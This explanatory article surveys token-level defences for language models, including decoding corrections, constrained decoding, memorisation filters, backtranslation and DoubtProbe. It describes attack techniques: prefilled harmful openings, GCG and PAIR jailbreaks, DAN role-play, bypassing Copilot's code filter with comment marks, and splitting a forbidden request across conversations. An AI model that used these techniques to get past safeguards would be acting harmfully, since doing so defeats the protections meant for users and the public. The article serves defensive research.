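# Token-level defences for language models when the attacker's goal is unknown

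## What is the attacker's goal, and what does a token-level defence do with it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. The model then repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Developers usually try to make a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests or by screening prompts and finished answers. A token-level defence instead changes, filters or stops the choice of next tokens while the model is writing.

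Ideally, a token-level defence would find the continuations (the sequences of tokens that could come next) that an attacker wants and make them less probable. But the defender rarely knows which continuations those are, so much of the research on these defences concerns proxies, which are quantities the defender can observe and hopes will track the attacker's goal.

### From probabilities to text

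Write $s$ for the prefix, meaning the prompt together with whatever part of the response the model has already written. For each candidate token the model computes a score, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With $\theta$ standing for the model, a token $v$ has probability $p_\theta(v \mid s)$ of coming next. The probability of a whole continuation $y$, made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens, $y_{<j}$, in place:

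$$p_\theta(y \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})$$

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys decoding methods and points out that greedy decoding is only locally optimal, so it can miss a highly probable sentence that starts with a less probable word. Top-k sampling instead draws at random from the $k$ most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

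Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, lets the size of the pool vary. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed it because no single $k$ suits every position in a text. Where dozens of words would do, a small $k$ throws away good ones. Where one or two words carry nearly all the probability, a large $k$ lets in bad ones, and the rescaling then makes those bad ones more likely than the model had them. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ satisfying

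$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} p_\theta(v \mid s) \geq p$$

and samples from that set. Developers often add a temperature $t$, which divides every logit before the softmax; values below one shift probability towards the tokens that already have most of it.

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so a single choice can redirect the rest of the text. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" will continue differently from one that begins "Billy woke up in a spaceship". Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested the idea on GPT-3.5 with seven tasks. They went through each response position by position, swapping in other probable tokens and sampling many new endings from each. They expected most swaps to change only the surface of the text, but they also found many positions where one token changed the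 final answer. In some cases that token was just a punctuation mark or a choice between "that" and "who".

The start of a response matters most for safety. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split a response into an opening and a remainder, so that for any given prompt

$$\Pr(\text{response}) = \Pr(\text{opening}) \times \Pr(\text{remainder} \mid \text{opening})$$

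They then supplied the opening themselves and let the model continue. With the pretrained Olmo-3-7B (2025), supplying two tokens raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. In a similar test on 200 unsafe requests, 42.4% of responses were harmful when they began with "Okay" and a comma, compared with 0.2% when they began with a full stop, two line breaks and then "Okay".

Readers would see no difference in meaning between those two openings. Wang and colleagues attribute the effects of openings to the kinds of document the model was trained on, and they showed this link directly for mathematics. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data, and starting a response with "Chicken" then made the retrained model reason through problems. This makes defence harder, because a defender can't infer a token's effect from its dictionary meaning.

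An attacker or defender who controls the first few tokens of an answer has a good deal of control over the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The pretrained Llama-2-7B (2023), which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 instructions in a standard test set. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. When they instead gave safety-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training assigned to the tokens of harmful answers. These differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

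### The attacker's problem

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts current jailbreaks by how attackers make them. Some attackers use a model's gradients to search for a string of characters to append to the request. Others put the request in a template that disguises it, such as a code-completion task. Others have a second language model write and refine the prompt.

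All of these fit one formal statement, which comes from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*. The attacker cannot change the model and can only choose the prompt, which is the whole of the prefix $s$ before the response begins. The attacker therefore solves

$$\max_{s} \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_{<j}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in \mathcal{H}$$

As above, the product is the probability of the continuation. The constraint specifies the attacker's goal through the goal set $\mathcal{H}$, which contains every continuation that would give the attacker what they want. The paper's example is a response beginning "Sure, here is how to make a bomb. First, ...". The attacker looks for the prompt that makes some member of $\mathcal{H}$ as probable as possible.

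Qi and colleagues describe how optimisation-based attacks maximise the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" and rely on the model to carry on from there. Writing out a complete harmful answer and optimising for that instead would be laborious, and the attacker may not know the answer.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the formula that a defender should lower the probability of sequences that serve the attacker's goal and raise the probability of sequences that fit human values, including safety. Once the second group is more probable than the first, the model will tend to respond safely.

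The second instruction can be followed only if safe sequences are still available to raise. In the first figure of their paper, Xu and colleagues show next-token probabilities for Vicuna-7B (2023) under GCG, a gradient-based attack. The token "Sure" dominates, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which tend to begin the model's refusals, are still near the top of the list.

Some invented numbers show what this means for decoding. Suppose that "Sure" has probability 0.80, "I" 0.10, "Here" 0.05, "Sorry" 0.03 and "As" 0.02. Greedy decoding picks "Sure" every time. Sampling from all five tokens gives a refusal opening ("I", "Sorry" or "As") in 15% of attempts. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.8$ keeps only "Sure", so a defence has to act before the truncation to preserve the refusal openings. Banning "Sure" is not enough either, because rescaling the remaining probabilities raises "Here" from 0.05 to 0.25, and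 "Here is how to" would suit the attacker just as well.

The example also makes the defender's job look a little easier than it is, since a first token is weak evidence of what comes next. "I" can begin both "I cannot help with that" and "I can help with that". Refusals at least have standard openings. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its responses to their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Harmful answers have no such standard form, which makes the first instruction hard to follow. Xu and colleagues write that it is hard to act on because the attacker's specific goal "often remains unknown", but that developers do know human values and safety standards. Their method uses that knowledge by comparing the model with a copy tuned to refuse.

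### What the defender sees

A defender who runs the model can see the prompt, the prefix and the probability of every candidate token at every step, whereas the attackers in the setting that Luo and Han study see only the text the model returns. A defender who uses the model through a commercial interface sees less than one who runs it, but some of these interfaces report the probabilities of the top few tokens, which is how Bigelow and colleagues could study GPT-3.5.

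Sometimes the defender can also read the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes between the prompt and the next-token probabilities. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes a family of detection methods that rely on these states or on gradients. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that in open-weight reasoning models of moderate size, the hidden state at the first token of the model's reasoning already strongly encodes whether the final response will refuse or comply.

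Token probabilities and hidden states carry information about what the model is going to do, but they contain information about the user's goal only to the extent that the prompt reveals it. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question about the same lock, these values can't distinguish between them.

The defender also lacks the full set of useful answers, which makes the second instruction harder to follow than it looks. The safety test set that Wang and colleagues used contains 250 harmless requests worded like harmful ones. When they forced Olmo-3-7B to begin its answers with "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and could refuse even a question about how to stop a Python process. A defender who only makes the model refuse more often, without knowing which answers honest users needed, ends up with a model that is safe but not very useful.

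The same gap appears with backdoors, where an attacker hides a trigger in a small part of a model's training data so that prompts containing it later produce the responses the attacker wants. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence that compares one model's token probabilities with another's, notes that the defender often doesn't know the trigger or the desired responses.

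### Prompt filters and output checks

Luo and Han divide defences into six stages: training, input guards, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guards. Token-level defences belong to the inference stage and differ from defences in the neighbouring stages mostly in when they act.

A prompt filter acts before the model writes anything. One common version rejects prompts that a small language model rates as very improbable. In tests on Vicuna-7B, Xu and colleagues found that such a filter stopped every GCG attack, which appends strings that look like gibberish, but had no effect on PAIR, in which a second language model writes the prompts in ordinary prose. Methods that modify the input, such as paraphrasing it or adding a reminder to behave responsibly, shift the next-token probabilities because they change the prefix. They do not count as token-level defences here because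 they leave the decoding rule unchanged.

A check on the finished response can use the whole answer, so it doesn't have to predict how a sentence will continue, but it can only block or revise what the model has already written. A token-level defence can redirect a response after two words, but its decision is then based on only those two words.

Token-level defences also need access to the decoding loop, which customers who use a model through an API often lack. Luo and Han evaluated 15 defences, all from the input-guard, input-modification and output-guard stages, because they considered these the easiest to apply.

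### Counting successful attacks

Researchers compare defences mainly by attack success rate, the share of attack prompts whose responses they count as meeting the attacker's goal. Xu and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of responses aligned with } \mathcal{H}}{\text{number of input queries}}$$

The numerator also depends on the unknown set $\mathcal{H}$, which evaluators cannot observe any better than the defender can. Xu and colleagues search each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" and count every response without one as a successful attack, even if it is rambling and off-topic. Aware of this problem, they also report a second score, for which GPT-4 rates the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Qi and colleagues have GPT-4 judge whether each response is harmful, and call the resulting rate the attack success rate if the test includes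 an attack and the harmfulness rate otherwise.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. Some researchers average over all attempts at a harmful request, while others count the request as a success for the attacker if any attempt gets through. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the first method gives 10% and the second, with five attempts, gives $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Luo and Han use the second method. When they sent Vicuna (2023) 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak, the success rate was 58% with five attempts per request, 83% with fifteen, 94% with thirty-six and 98% with eighty. For GPT-4o (2024), the rate rose from 7% with five attempts to 11% with eighty.

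## What would a defender do if the goal were known?

Suppose the defender could tell, for any finished continuation, whether it belongs to the goal set $\mathcal{H}$. The natural aim would be to stop the model from ever producing anything in $\mathcal{H}$ and otherwise leave its behaviour unchanged. Bayes' rule gives the token probabilities that achieve exactly this. Nobody can compute them for a real jailbreak, but they are a standard for judging the methods in use.

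### The exact correction

Write $h(s)$ for the probability that the model, continuing from the prefix $s$ in its ordinary way, produces something in $\mathcal{H}$:

$$h(s) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} p_\theta(y \mid s)$$

Let $(s, x)$ be the same prefix with the token $x$ added. The defender wants the probability of $x$ given that the whole continuation $y$ turns out to lie outside $\mathcal{H}$. By Bayes' rule, this is

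$$\Pr(x \mid s,\, y \notin \mathcal{H}) = \frac{p_\theta(x \mid s)\,\bigl(1 - h(s, x)\bigr)}{1 - h(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model picks $x$ and then continues harmlessly. The denominator is the total probability of a harmless continuation, and dividing by it makes the corrected values sum to one.

If the defender applies this correction at every step, each step's denominator cancels the factor $1 - h$ from the step before. A complete continuation then has probability $p_\theta(y \mid s) / (1 - h(s))$ if it is outside $\mathcal{H}$ and zero if it is inside. Every harmless continuation becomes more probable by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. The formula fails only when $h(s) = 1$, because every continuation the model could produce is then harmful.

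Here is an example with invented numbers. After some jailbreak prompt, the model will begin with "Sure", "I" or "Here".

| Token | Original probability | $h$ after the token | Probability × (1 − $h$) | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.21 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.71 |
| "Here" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.19, which is $1 - h(s)$, so without a defence the attack succeeds 81% of the time. After the correction, "I" is the most probable opening. "Sure" still has probability 0.21, because 5% of the time the model would have followed it with something harmless, such as an offer to explain why the request is dangerous. Exact conditioning therefore differs from banning a word. A response that begins with "I" still has a 10% chance of turning harmful, and the same formula removes that chance at later steps by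 lowering the probability of the tokens that lead to harm.

### What a wrong guess costs

A defender who doesn't know $\mathcal{H}$ has to exclude some other set $G$ and hope that it is close enough. If the defender removes $G$ exactly and rescales the rest, the attack success rate becomes

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{H} \text{ outside } G)}{1 - P(G)}$$

where $P$ is the model's original probability of each set, given the prompt.

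Banning "Sure" is one such guess, with $G$ containing every continuation that starts with that word. In the invented example, $P(\mathcal{H})$ is 0.81, $P(G)$ is 0.80, and $P(G \cap \mathcal{H})$ is 0.76, so $G$ covers 94% of $\mathcal{H}$. The attack still succeeds $0.05 / 0.20 = 25\%$ of the time, because rescaling multiplies the remaining harmful probability by five. The ban also removes 0.04 of the 0.19 harmless probability, or 21%.

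It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of odds. Let $r$ be the share of $\mathcal{H}$ that the guess covers and $f$ the share of harmless probability that it removes by mistake. Then

$$\text{odds of success after} = \frac{P(\mathcal{H})}{1 - P(\mathcal{H})} \times \frac{1 - r}{1 - f}$$

With the numbers above, the guess cuts the odds by a factor of about 13. If a prompt had only a 10% chance of producing something harmful, this would reduce the chance to less than 1%. Here the attacker started at 81%, so the chance falls to 25%. Reducing it to 1% without improving $f$ would require a guess that covers 99.8% of $\mathcal{H}$. A guess that works well on ordinary harmful requests can therefore do badly against an optimised jailbreak, because the prompt is optimised to raise $P(\mathcal{H})$.

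### Why the harm probability is hard to compute

The correction needs $h$ after every candidate token at every step, and $h$ is a sum over whole continuations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ continuations of 50 tokens. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) explains that the same problem arises for any condition on a complete text. In its example, a response must end with "so the answer is", and working out how much a given next word helps means adding up the probabilities of all the texts that could come between that word and the ending.

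A written list of $\mathcal{H}$ solves this only in special cases. If the attacker needs the response to begin with one particular string, $h$ is the product of that string's token probabilities, and a single pass through the model gives all of them. If the string can appear anywhere in the response, computing $h$ requires summing over everything the model might write before it.

The defender could instead estimate $h$ by sampling continuations and counting how many fall in $\mathcal{H}$. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many samples this takes. If the harmful set has probability 0.01, the defender needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one member of it. If the set has probability 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples. A token-level defence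 would need an estimate like this for each plausible next token at each step.

Rejection sampling gets the right distribution without computing $h$. The defender lets the model finish a response, and if the response falls in $\mathcal{H}$, discards it and tries again. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe this as the simplest unbiased method, but impractical when few samples pass. The average number of attempts is $1/(1 - h(s))$, which is about five in the invented example but would be a thousand against a jailbreak that works 99.9% of the time.

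A defender can also train a classifier to predict $1 - h$ from the unfinished response, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) do in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*.

### Goals that fit a pattern

The calculation becomes feasible when $\mathcal{H}$ is a pattern that a simple machine can recognise and when a simpler model is used in place of the language model. Zhang and colleagues combine these ideas in a system called Ctrl-G.

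The machine is a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, moves between them as it reads each token, and accepts the text if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. An automaton for the phrase "gets cold" needs three states: nothing matched yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found. A defender with a blocklist would swap the accepting and non-accepting states, so that the automaton accepts only texts that don't contain the phrase.

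The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. It generates text by moving between $d$ hidden states, where each move depends only on the current state and each state has its own fixed token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues train it on text sampled from the language model so that it imitates that model's output. Its future depends on the past only through the current hidden state, so there is no need to list continuations. Let $u_t(z, a)$ be the probability that the automaton ends up accepting, given hidden state $z$ and automaton state $a$ after $t$ tokens. Working backwards from the last token,

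$$u_t(z, a) = \sum_{z'} \Pr(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} \Pr(x \mid z')\, u_{t+1}\bigl(z', \delta(a, x)\bigr)$$

where $\delta(a, x)$ is the automaton state that follows $a$ when the next token is $x$. Averaging $u_t$ over the hidden states that fit the text so far gives an estimate of $1 - h$, which goes into the exact correction in place of the true value. For $n$ tokens and an automaton with $m$ transitions, the work grows as $n m d^2$, which is linear in the length of the text instead of exponential.

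In a story-writing test, Ctrl-G on TULU2-7B (2023), with 32,768 hidden states, met every requirement for key phrases and length. GPT-4 (2023), given the same requirements as instructions, met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions on average. Human raters slightly preferred GPT-4's continuations, rating them 4.40 out of 5 against 4.08 for Ctrl-G's.

Many deployed systems save compute by masking (giving zero probability to) only those tokens that would make the requirement impossible to meet. A mask removes tokens with $h = 1$ and leaves the others in their original proportions. In the invented example it would do nothing at the first step, since even "Sure" has $h = 0.95$. It would act only when one more token would complete something in $\mathcal{H}$, after the model had written nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues show the effect on quality by requiring a sentence to end with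 "in the park". A masking tool added the phrase to an unrelated fragment, whereas Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Later papers have covered more kinds of pattern and measured how much the methods slow generation. Dang and colleagues tested their methods on function calls written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). Masking slowed generation by about 10% at most, while adding a hidden Markov model made it 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on the number of hidden states. Their methods also handle nondeterministic automata, which can be far smaller than deterministic ones because they can follow several paths at once. For a rule about the 30th token from the end of a text, a nondeterministic automaton needs a number of states proportional to 30, while a deterministic one needs on the order of $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

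The drawback is that one text can then have several accepting paths, so adding up paths counts it more than once. Sun and Meel (2026) note in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that exact counting for these automata is #P-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Their method, NFA-LM, samples accepted continuations and assigns each to a single path, which gives an estimate with a provable error bound. With Gemma-4-E2B (2026), it satisfied all 500 test patterns in an average of 28.5 seconds each, while Ctrl-G finished 217 within the 256-second limit. A masking tool also satisfied all 500, in 2.5 seconds each, but an AI judge rated its text 1.84 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.48 for NFA-LM.

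Sun and Meel's error bound covers the hidden Markov model but not the difference between that model and the language model it imitates. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) conditions the simpler model on the text so far, then computes the exact probability, under that model, that a given keyword will appear later. The difference between the two models could matter a good deal for safety. The simpler model learns from ordinary samples, which presumably contain few jailbreaks, so its estimates are likely to be worst on the prefixes where a defender needs them most. The tests above concern required keywords, lengths and syntax, and Zhang and colleagues mention blocking a list of bad words only as future work.

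### Blocking memorised text

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker may try to make a model reproduce private or copyrighted passages. The defender has the target of this attack on disk, whereas for jailbreaks there is no list or pattern to start from.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) describe a defence for this case, MemFree, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. At each step, MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data, and if so it makes the model choose another. To make the check fast, they store the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags one that was never stored. By storing only runs that occur more than once, they fitted the filter for an 800-gigabyte dataset into 1.6 gigabytes.

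The MemFree filter worked as designed, but models still leaked training data. In tests on GPT-Neo models (2021) with up to 6 billion parameters, it made outputs much less similar to the training text overall, but some remained close copies. Because MemFree is a mask, it may change only about one token in ten and let the model continue the passage from there. Some near-copies passed the filter because they contained misspellings, altered punctuation and spacing, or "&" in place of "and", although no one had prompted the models to evade it.

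Users can also get around exact matching on purpose. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the option on, Copilot did not reproduce a well-known function from the game Quake. But when Ippolito and colleagues put Python comment marks in front of the prompt, or translated its variable names into French, Copilot wrote out the function with the same change.

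Here $G$ is the set of exact copies, and $\mathcal{H}$ also contains the near copies. Cooper and colleagues report that, for one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B (2023) produced the exact continuation with probability 0.143 and two close variants with probabilities 0.148 and 0.067. The probability of an exact or near copy was therefore at least 0.358. By the wrong-guess formula, a filter that removed only the exact passage would leave a near copy with a probability of at least $0.215 / 0.857$, or 25%.

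A defender can't list all the near copies as well. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token passage has more than $10^{12}$ variants with at most two substituted tokens. Most of these are very improbable, so they search for the likely ones with a version of beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial texts at each step. This gives a lower bound on the total probability of a near copy, using about as much compute as 20 samples. With OLMo 2 32B (2025), they counted a Wikipedia passage as extractable if the model would reproduce it at least once in a thousand attempts. They found that 1.42% of passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% when near copies were included. Some passages in their experiments had no chance of appearing verbatim but a chance of over 85% of appearing as a near copy. The lower bound is useful for finding leaks, but a defender needs an upper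 bound to promise that a model won't leak.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) needs no list of protected texts. The method pairs the main model with a smaller "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and mixes their token probabilities so that the output never strays from what the safe model would write by more than a total allowance set by the user. Steps where the models agree use little of this allowance, which leaves more for later, and a prompt that looks memorised, such as the first line of a famous novel, reduces it from the start. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B (2024) as the main model, generation took about 1.1 times as long. The formal guarantee limits distance from the safe model, not copying itself, so it protects a passage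 only if the safe model would be unlikely to write it.

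## Why can the defender not observe the goal, or simply infer it?

A defence against jailbreaks, unlike a filter for memorised text, has no list to work from, and several obstacles make one hard to compile. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher runs an assistant that discusses its detective novels but must not reveal the endings. The attacker is a reader who wants a spoiler, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains every response that provides one.

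### A moving target

The contents of $\mathcal{H}$ change with every request. For one novel, the set contains responses that name the gardener as the murderer, and for another, responses that reveal the victim faked his own death. A list that covers the first ending does not cover the second. The publisher at least knows its own catalogue, whereas an attacker can ask a general-purpose model about any subject.

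Even a single ending can be worded in many ways. The assistant could write "The gardener did it", hint at the man with the shears, or put the answer in a limerick. Li and colleagues say that backdoors are hard to counter when a model writes free text mainly because attackers' content can take "infinitely many" forms. Many earlier backdoor defences dealt with classification or multiple-choice questions, where a model has only a few possible outputs. SANDE, an earlier defence that did cover free text, required the defender to retrain the model and to know at least part of the attacker's content in advance.

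The defender can't infer the goal from a token's high probability either. Li and colleagues point out that a token may be very probable simply because of grammar or context. For example, a model that has just written "Agatha" will probably write "Christie" next, even when nobody has attacked it.

Like "I" at the start of a response, "The murderer is" can lead to a harmful or a harmless answer, such as "the gardener" or "revealed in the last chapter, so I won't spoil it". A defence that acts at "is" will sometimes interrupt a harmless answer, but one that waits for the next word may be too late. How long a defence has to wait must be found by experiment, and probably differs between kinds of request.

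An attacker who has studied the defence can also choose a goal to suit it. If the publisher announces that the assistant will never name a murderer, some readers will try to learn the motive instead. In the wrong-guess formula, $r$ is the share of $\mathcal{H}$ that the defender's guess covers. Against this kind of attacker, the defender can count only on the lowest $r$ among the goals the attacker would accept. If the guess covers 99% of $\mathcal{H}$ for one goal and 40% for another, and removes nothing harmless, it cuts the odds of success by a factor of 100 for the first goal but by less than two for the second.

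### The same answer in honest hands

A critic who has finished the novel might ask the assistant the same question as the spoiler-hunter and need the same answer. That answer is in $\mathcal{H}$ for one of them but not for the other, so the text alone cannot determine whether an answer is in $\mathcal{H}$.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the question and 20 of them want to spoil the book for others. Refusing everyone fails 980 honest readers, and answering everyone helps 20 attackers. If the defender can't tell the two groups apart, refusal is the better policy only when

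$$20 \times \text{cost of helping an attacker} > 980 \times \text{cost of refusing an honest reader}$$

so a leaked ending would have to be at least 49 times as bad as an unhelpful refusal. The safety standards on which Xu and colleagues have developers rely can help with the two costs, but not with how many of the people asking are attackers.

### Goals split across several answers

A patient reader may be able to learn the ending without asking for it. They could ask who had the key to the greenhouse, who was left-handed, and who inherits the house. Each answer would be acceptable in a reading guide, but together they identify the gardener.

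Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call requests of this kind Mosaic Prompts. They treat a forbidden text as a structure filled with permissible parts. A user can request the parts in separate conversations, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time never has access to all of them. They consider defence against such requests futile in most cases, but add that the attack may not always work, because it can require the user to know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, a model that can write the letters of the alphabet supplies all the parts of every forbidden text, but a user who must already know how to arrange them learns nothing from the model.

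Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, build a formal account of the problem around two kinds of attacker. A security adversary succeeds if a single response falls in a forbidden set, as in the definition of $\mathcal{H}$ used so far. Their definition even assumes that both sides know this set, since either can check whether a given response belongs to it. An inferential adversary succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden conclusion, whatever the individual responses look like. If the attacker gives the correct conclusion probability $p_0$ before the conversation and $p_1$ after it, the leakage is

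$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

A reader who goes from 10% to 90% confidence that the gardener did it gains 1.98 units, using natural logarithms. A reader who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% gains only 0.02, although both become nine times as confident. The logarithm is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the factor of $p_1$ in front of it.

A defender can cap the expected leakage per answer at some value $\varepsilon$. In the simplest version, the system returns the model's real answer with probability $t$ and an empty reply otherwise, where

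$$t = \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\right)$$

and $L$ is the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause. If $L$ is 2 and the cap is 0.5, the system answers a quarter of the time. Honest users whose questions go through this system then get a quarter of the value they would otherwise have had, assuming that an empty reply is worth nothing to them. The caps also add up over several questions. To keep ten answers within the same total of 0.5, even in the favourable case where dependence between answers adds nothing, the cap per answer has to be 0.05, and the system answers 2.5% of the time.

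The paper also proves, more generally, that any mechanism that guarantees such a cap limits what an honest user can learn. The limit is stricter the more the user's question overlaps with the forbidden one. Someone asking how to pronounce the detective's name, for example, need not lose any information.

The theorem applies to defences that guarantee a cap on leakage in the worst case, so it does not establish how much a defence must sacrifice if it only lowers leakage on average. The guarantee is also difficult to use in practice, because calculating $L$ requires the defender to specify the forbidden questions and their answers, which a defender against jailbreaks does not know.

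### Guessing the request from the answer

A language model might be able to infer the attacker's goal instead. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) start from the defended model's draft response, because an attacker writes the prompt but influences the response only indirectly. Their method has four steps.

1. The model responds to the prompt as usual, but the system holds the draft back. If the draft is already a refusal, the user receives a standard refusal and the process ends.
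2. A language model reads the draft, without the prompt, and guesses what request it answers. Its instructions tell it to give the most harmful guess if several are possible.
3. The system checks whether the guess fits the draft. If it doesn't, the user receives the draft.
4. The original model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the user receives a standard refusal. Otherwise the user receives the original draft, unchanged.

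Suppose a reader disguises a request for a spoiler as an elaborate game about a gardening club, and the assistant's draft names the murderer. A model that sees only the draft might infer that the request was "Tell me who the murderer is". The assistant then receives this plain request, which it can refuse even though it failed to refuse the disguised one.

The check in step 3 uses token probabilities. With $s'$ for the guessed request and $y_1$ to $y_N$ for the first $N$ tokens of the draft, the system computes

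$$\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid s', y_{<j})$$

and discards the guess if $\ell$ is too low. In the main experiments the threshold was −2, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.14 per token. Without this check, bad guesses made the system refuse harmless requests. On a standard test of response quality, scored from 1 to 10, Vicuna-13B (2023) fell from 6.80 with no defence to 6.11 without the check and 6.34 with it.

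Wang and colleagues tested the method on 50 harmful requests with three models from 2023. The table shows the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes and refines the jailbreak prompts.

| Model | No defence | Backtranslation, attack made without it | Backtranslation, attack made against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 36% | 2% | 6% |
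| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 6% | 44% |

The method beat the three other defences tested by a wide margin in the hardest case, where PAIR could query the defended Vicuna-13B. PAIR succeeded at least 94% of the time against each of the other three. But the scoring was lenient towards the defences, because GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

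Backtranslation raised the average response time on harmless prompts from 42 to 87 seconds. Refusals usually have standard openings, so the system can generate and check only the first 20 tokens of the second response. This cut the time to 50 seconds, but the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna-13B rose from 2% to 4%.

The method depends on a model that refuses harmful requests when they are stated plainly, so it adds little to a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may miss the harmful intent, especially if the response is in cipher, and that they did not test gradient-based attacks designed against the defence. Backtranslation also recovers a request, not the purpose behind it, so if the critic and the spoiler-hunter receive the same draft, the system makes the same guess for both.

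### Checking whether a request survives simplification

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) works from the prompt alone. It starts from the premise that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but scatter or disguise the information needed to carry it out. Simplifying such a prompt is likely to remove some of that information, and the defender can treat the loss as a warning even without working out the goal.

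One branch of the system first reduces the request to a structured list of its contents. It then writes a new request from that list alone. Finally, it compares the original, the list and the reconstruction, and flags the request if important content or relations between the parts have disappeared. In parallel, a separate branch assesses directly whether the original prompt is unsafe. The system blocks the request if either branch flags it. The target model can write its response while these checks run, but the system withholds it until they finish.

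Yin and colleagues support the reconstruction step with a short proof. Write $f(Q)$ for the structured list made from request $Q$, and suppose that two requests produce the same list although they differ in some important respect:

$$f(Q_1) = f(Q_2) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(Q_1) \neq \phi(Q_2)$$

where $\phi$ picks out the respect in which they differ. Anything that sees only the list must treat the two requests alike, so it can't be sure to restore the difference. This proves that the reconstruction can't recover lost information. It doesn't prove that jailbreaks lose more than honest requests do. A request to seat forty wedding guests according to a dozen rules would also trigger a warning if the list left out a few of the rules.

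In tests, false alarms of that sort were fairly rare. With Qwen2.5-72B (2024), the average attack success rate over nine sets of attack prompts fell from 23.7% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 1.9%. With Llama-3.1-70B (2024), attack success fell from 38.7% to 4.4%, and such refusals rose from 0.2% to 4.6%. The system added about 5% to response time on the Qwen model, though this was measured on only five harmless and five harmful prompts.

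DAN prompts, which use role-play in ordinary prose, accounted for more than four-fifths of the 3.3% average success rate that remained. They still succeeded 24.9% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 42.8% without a defence. When Yin and colleagues ran the simplify-and-reconstruct branch alone, it had almost no effect on DAN prompts, which succeeded 42.3% of the time. It worked far better on prompts that embed a request in code, cutting their success rate from 15.2% to 0.4%.

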